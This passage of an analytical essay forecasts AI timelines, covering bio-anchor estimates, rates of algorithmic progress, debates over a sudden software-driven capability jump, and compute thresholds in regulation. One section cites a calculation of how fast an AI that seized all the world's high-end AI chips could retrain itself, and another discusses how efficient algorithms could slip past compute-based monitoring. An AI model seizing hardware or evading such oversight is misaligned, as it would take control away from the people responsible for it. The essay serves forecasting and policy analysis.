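For example, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows a thousandfold in three years. A compute requirement a thousand times lower would therefore be met three years sooner.

| Growth in effective compute per year | F = 10 | F = 1,000 | F = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 5.0 years | 10 years |
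| 10.7-fold | 1.0 years | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 20-fold | 0.8 years | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |

Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5-fold growth. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published a revised version of her model in 2023, forecast 3.6-fold growth, and that actual growth was 10.7-fold. If we combine that article's figure for growth in computation with a higher estimate of progress in algorithms, we get roughly 20-fold growth.

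The million column is relevant because the alien might lower some anchors more than others. The lifetime and genome anchors would fall a thousandfold. But with current methods, the number of training examples a network needs grows roughly in proportion to its size. A network a thousandth of the size would therefore need about a thousandth of the examples, and each example would take a thousandth of the computation, so the three horizon anchors could fall up to a millionfold. The evolution anchor would not change, because worms account for most of the computation it counts.

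The faster AI is already improving, the less time an efficient design saves. A design a thousand times more efficient would save two or three years at today's rates of growth, but 7.5 years if growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year.

### A lower floor is not a lower price today

All of these figures assume that developers can use the alien's design as soon as they know it is possible. But its existence would only show how far the requirement could eventually fall.

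Suppose that training a human-level AI with today's methods would take 10³⁰ FLOP, and developers can afford 10²⁷. Suppose also that each year they can afford 3.6 times as much as the year before, and better algorithms cut the FLOP required to a third of the previous year's figure. Developers could then afford the training after 2.9 years, when it would take about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Now suppose astronomers discover the alien, which shows that the requirement could fall to 10²⁴. Developers would still build human-level AI in 2.9 years, using methods that need about 40,000 times more computation than the alien's.

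The discovery would shorten our forecast if we had expected algorithms to stop improving. Suppose we had believed that better algorithms could cut the computation needed only tenfold, to 10²⁹ FLOP. They would reach this limit after about two years, and developers would then have to wait for more computing power, so human-level AI would take 3.6 years. Learning that the limit was much lower would bring the forecast back to 2.9 years, about eight months sooner.

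Yearly improvements in algorithms are how engineers would approach the alien's efficiency. Dividing today's requirement by a thousand because of the alien, and also assuming that algorithms will keep improving threefold a year, would therefore count the same gain twice.

Cotra's model included limits of this kind. For the medium-horizon anchor, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two years until they had reduced it by a factor of 1,000, around 2040. Raising that limit because of the alien would increase the chance of transformative AI arriving in the 2040s or later, but would barely affect the chance of it arriving earlier.

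Algorithms that improve threefold a year improve a thousandfold in just over six years. If that rate has applied to the skills transformative AI needs, algorithms have already improved as much as Cotra allowed for this anchor. In that case, either her limit was too low or progress in algorithms should be about to slow sharply.

### Hearing about the alien and catching one

Engineers would learn from radio contact with the alien that a better design exists, but not what it is. The news might still lead companies to invest more in unusual designs.

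A captured alien would be much more useful, because scientists could study its brain. But they already study human brains and have not worked out how these produce general intelligence. The alien's brain would be easier to study in one respect, because it would have a thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. That is still about 600 times as many as a fruit fly has, and even a complete wiring diagram, which scientists have for the fly, doesn't explain how a brain learns.

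In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence comes from an undiscovered learning algorithm that people can understand and that is very different from today's artificial networks. He thinks it plausible, meaning a chance above 25%, that once someone understood the algorithm, training an AI with it would cost less than $10 million.

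Cotra thought a machine would need about 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime involves, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Byrnes objects that this counts the inefficiency twice. The estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s already describes what a computer would need to do the brain's work. On the hardware he had in mind, that would take about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's power. He sees no good reason to multiply by another thousand for inefficiency, which would give 200 megawatts.

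He expects the right multiplier to be well below 1 once programmers have had a few years to improve their software. For example, a ring of 30 neurons might produce a steady rhythm, such as the one an animal uses to walk. A programmer could replace the whole ring with one line of code for a sine wave.

Cotra also doubted the lifetime anchor because companies could already have afforded training runs of that size and had not produced transformative AI. Byrnes answers that "People can't use an algorithm that doesn't yet exist." This is a fair reply, but it also limits how useful the alien example is for forecasting, because an efficient method saves no time until someone finds it.

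Even then, Byrnes guesses that developers would need three to six years to build the chips, software and expertise for a new kind of algorithm. Artificial networks took about seven years to get from an influential image-recognition network in 2012 to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, ordinary progress would provide a thousandfold gain in 2.9 years, before the alien's method was ready. The captured alien would bring human-level AI forward only if its method worked much faster than that or did something that more computing power can't, such as learning from as little experience as a person does.

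### What happened to the forecasts

Six years after Cotra's report, we can compare her assumptions with what happened. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation. Her biggest error was about algorithms. She expected their efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but it grew by about 200%, which means it tripled each year.

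Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image-recognition networks from different years until each matched the best network of 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less computation than in 2012, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a simple test but not for a system that nobody has built. She also said she had spent the least time on this part of her model.

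Hernandez and Brown warned that their figure might be too low, because they measured how much less computation it took to do something that networks could already do. Before a new ability first appears, the gains may be far larger, because researchers are moving from methods that would take an astronomical amount of computation to ones that work at all. This suggests that progress towards the alien's design might come in large jumps, which a formula that assumes steady growth can't predict.

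Davidson's version of the model gave a median of 2043. Crox put in Epoch's growth rates and got 2030. This correction moved the date 13 years earlier, more than twice as far as a design needing a thousandth of the compute would move it if compute grew four-fold a year.

Later estimates of algorithmic progress are higher still. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from many tests into one scale of ability and estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress to algorithms.

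Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, also reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in AI ability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were the most capable models available at the time. Outsiders had usually guessed higher, so they probably underestimated how much algorithms contributed.

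Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so we have to allow for six years of improvement before comparing them with 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold a year, algorithms are now about 730 times as efficient as in 2020, and if it has grown sixfold, about 47,000 times. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today would therefore have needed between 7 × 10²⁸ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020. That is more than the lifetime anchor, but the short-horizon anchor is still 20 to 1,400 times larger. At recent growth rates, developers would close that gap in about one to three years.

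Another comparison uses the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR measures for AI models. This is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks and now reaches up to 27 hours. It was about an hour in March 2025. Twenty-seven hours falls within Cotra's medium range of 17 minutes to 12 days. But her horizon is how long a model must wait for useful feedback in training, so the match doesn't show that the medium-horizon anchor is right.

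Models also do worse when success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. The alien would need this kind of judgment to do science, and increases in effective compute may not improve it as quickly as they improve coding.

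The growth rate of AI ability is rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress inside the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), ability is advancing about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

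Doubling the speed of progress squares g in the formula and halves the years saved. If effective compute had been growing 10.7-fold a year and that progress doubled in speed, a thousandfold saving would bring human-level AI about a year and a half closer.

Some of this progress could bring human-level AI closer while doing little to help a system as small as the alien's brain. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) raises the possibility that many new algorithms only work, or are only worth using, with larger amounts of training compute.

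## How much further could AI improve on fixed hardware?

If a brain a thousand times smaller than ours could match us, a human-level AI that used as much computation as our brains would be far from the best its chips could run. Its developers could keep improving it without buying new hardware. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) describes a "software feedback loop", in which AI develops better software, including algorithms for training models and ways of using computation while they run. The loop would work like this:

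1. An AI becomes as good at AI research as people are, on chips that already exist.
2. Its developers run many copies and set them to look for better methods.
3. A better method gets more out of the same chips, so the next AI is cleverer or there are more copies of it.
4. The new AI does the next round of research faster, unless the remaining improvements are harder to find.

Bostrom summed up the last step in a rough formula:

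rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Progress speeds up only if optimisation power grows faster than recalcitrance.

### Hardware overhang

Suppose a group of data centres performs 10²⁰ FLOP/s and each human-level AI needs 10¹⁵, so the data centres can run 100,000 of them. Then someone discovers a method as efficient as the alien's, which needs only 10¹². The same chips could now run 100 million AIs. Or, if the method allows it, they might run the original 100,000 a thousand times faster, so that each does a year's thinking in about nine hours.

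Existing computers could support many more minds, or much better ones, as soon as somebody finds the right method. This is called a hardware overhang. It builds up only if the method arrives late and suddenly. If methods improve a little every month, developers use each gain as it comes.

A newcomer with a much better method might not have to build its own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded AI developers together probably have less than half of the world's AI computing power.

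### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes thinks existing hardware could run much more capable AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that language models will never be able to found a company and build it into a billion-dollar business without human help. He expects researchers to build AI that can do this by discovering how the human cortex learns. He thinks the cortex's learning method must be fairly simple, even if it is hard to find, because the cortex has about 100 million repeating units and the instructions for growing it fit in a small genome.

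Byrnes guesses that an AI of this kind could run on one gaming graphics card and would need little more hardware to train. With his figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a brain, thirty years of learning comes to 10²³ FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 38 years at its advertised speed. He expects training to take a couple of weeks because developers could split up the work. That would require about a thousand cards, which many companies could afford. He thinks tens of thousands of groups or people could train a superintelligence.

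Byrnes thinks that once the new method did anything impressive, it would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, and that this would take at most two years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that he says assumes millions of person-years.

Byrnes's reason is that language models start by imitating human writing, which gives them useful abilities early but makes it hard to go beyond what people know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. If it could reach human level that way, developers could improve it further by adding artificial neurons, speeding it up, or copying it and pooling what the copies learn. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of these AIs.

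Byrnes answered the objection that AI companies would already have found such a method by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had gone unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. This fits his view that a discovery can take a very long time, but it counts against his expectation that language models will remain ordinary research tools. Language models might find the new method themselves.

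### Cannell's case against one

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell argued that programmers soon learn to use each generation of hardware about as well as anyone can. His example is video games. Programmers got everything they could out of the Atari 2600 long ago, and nobody will ever run a modern game engine on one. Each new generation of hardware allowed better games, and programmers took only a few years to exploit it. If AI works the same way, a large overhang of unused hardware potential never has time to build up.

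Byrnes partly agrees. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that researchers quickly approach the limit of what one kind of method can do. He gives the example of nanochat, a small language model that costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 in 2019. That is a 600-fold saving in seven years, which he tentatively divides up as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
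|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or slightly less than twofold a year. Better learning algorithms account for only a factor of five. Byrnes and Cannell therefore disagree mainly about whether a very different and much better method remains to be found. We can't settle that by looking at video games, because game programmers already knew the basic methods for drawing a scene.

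Cannell doubts that such a method exists, because evolution and AI researchers, searching separately, both arrived at neural networks. He also thinks the brain's physical efficiency leaves little room for improvement. He says he has found possible software gains of "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude, but says AI would need much of that just to become powerful.

He also calculated how fast an AI could retrain itself if it took over every high-end AI chip in the world. He put the total at under a million chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In a week, a million would perform:

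10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 600,000 seconds = 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Cannell assumed that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and that each further level of ability takes ten times as much as the one before. Under these assumptions, a week of training would take an AI nearly three levels above human at the low end of the range, but less than one level at the high end.

Cannell's argument against a rapid jump therefore depends on training requiring a lot of compute. If Byrnes is right that it takes about 10²³ FLOP, Cannell's own method allows a very fast jump. Hardware has also become less of a limit since 2023, and Epoch AI reports that yearly spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion.

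One of Cannell's readers expected something between a jump within days and no jump at all. They thought software would improve about a hundredfold in 6 to 12 months before slow, expensive hardware changes became necessary.

### How much room is left?

In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how far AI software could improve before reaching its limits. They estimated that, after the first AI that could do all of AI research by itself, the training compute needed for the same ability could eventually fall by roughly 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

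They used human learning as a reference point because the brain shows that at least its own level of efficiency is possible. Suppose the first AI to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, so matching the brain's efficiency would reduce training compute by four orders of magnitude. Any further savings would have to come from learning more efficiently than people do.

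For that part, Davidson interviewed people about how software might surpass the brain and how much each improvement might save, then asked others to review the results. One reviewer suggested that further fundamental improvements were possible, and Davidson allowed for them so that the estimate would not be too cautious.

Most of the range therefore comes from educated guesses. Davidson calls the estimates of the limits "especially speculative" and accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in their model. If we found the alien and it had fewer neurons than we do, not just smaller ones, its 10²¹ FLOP of lifetime learning would confirm that software can be at least three orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain.

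### Does better software need more chips?

Researchers usually have to test a new method to find out whether it works, and tests use computing power. A company that can spend 10²⁷ FLOP a year on experiments can run 10,000 that take 10²³ each, or 100 that take 10²⁵. A million brilliant AI researchers could choose better experiments, but they would have the same amount of computing power to run them. If a method had to be tested at full scale, they would spend much of their time waiting for results.

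*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on scale. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the key innovations of that period in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the improvement came from methods whose advantage over their predecessors grows with the amount of computation. The main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

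A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year, while a tenfold gain over the same period is only about 1.2-fold a year. If hardware stopped growing, progress in algorithms might fall towards the lower rate. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* warns that these methods can support an argument for or against a software-driven explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

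Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how AI progress would change if growth in computing power slowed. They assumed that investment in compute also drives progress in algorithms, which rules out runaway improvement from software alone. Their model therefore isn't evidence that such improvement is impossible.

Direct estimates of how much AI speeds up research have risen. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20%, partly because research also needs compute for experiments. METR more recently found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests a larger effect. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

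That is the best evidence against the objection, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's computing power was also growing quickly, so its experience doesn't show how fast software would improve with a fixed supply of chips.

Byrnes's brain-like AI would largely avoid the need for large experiments. If a complete training run took 10²³ FLOP, the company with 10²⁷ FLOP to use each year could do 10,000 runs. That need is therefore a good reason to doubt a sudden jump from today's language models, but a much weaker reason to doubt one if somebody discovers a new method that takes little compute.

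### Rules based on training compute

Regulators need a way to decide which AI models are powerful enough to require extra safeguards. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that developers had been using ever larger training runs to build more capable, and therefore riskier, models. Training compute was convenient to measure, but the paper recommended that regulators update their thresholds and use other measures too.

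The European Union's AI Act imposes extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. As computing power gets cheaper, more models exceed this threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) predicted that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either deal with a large number of models or raise their thresholds.

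But better algorithms are a reason to lower compute thresholds, because the compute needed for the same ability keeps falling. Developers can match a model without crossing the threshold after ln F ÷ ln g years, where F is now the model's training compute divided by the threshold and g is the factor by which better algorithms reduce the compute needed each year.

Suppose training a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, another developer could train an equally capable model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 months.

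The rate may be higher for developers catching up with an ability that others already have, partly because they can train on the output of existing models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this catch-up rate at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, compared with an older estimate of threefold. The table also shows how long the required compute would take to fall to 10²³ FLOP, which a thousand gaming cards could perform in two weeks.

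| Yearly improvement | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The threshold would still cover the newest models as long as developers kept training them with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it would stop covering abilities that had seemed to need regulation a year or two earlier.

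A training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has already failed to cover some leading models. Anthropic described that figure as a starting point for regulation when it backed SB 53, California's AI safety law, but most of its own 2026 models used less compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June, although this might bring more of its own models under the rules. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would offset that tenfold cut in about 15 months.

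International agreements could have the same problem. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) discusses Plan A, a proposal under which developers could publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less compute than outsiders thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to exploit better algorithms too. Forum user Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had disclosed figures for most but not all of its models, so the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Byrnes thinks monitoring giant data centres would help only slightly against a brain-like AI, because developers wouldn't need such a data centre.

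Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. A company couldn't get around such a limit by using a more efficient algorithm, because the limit applies to the model's performance rather than the computation behind it. But Kaplan points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing the limit.
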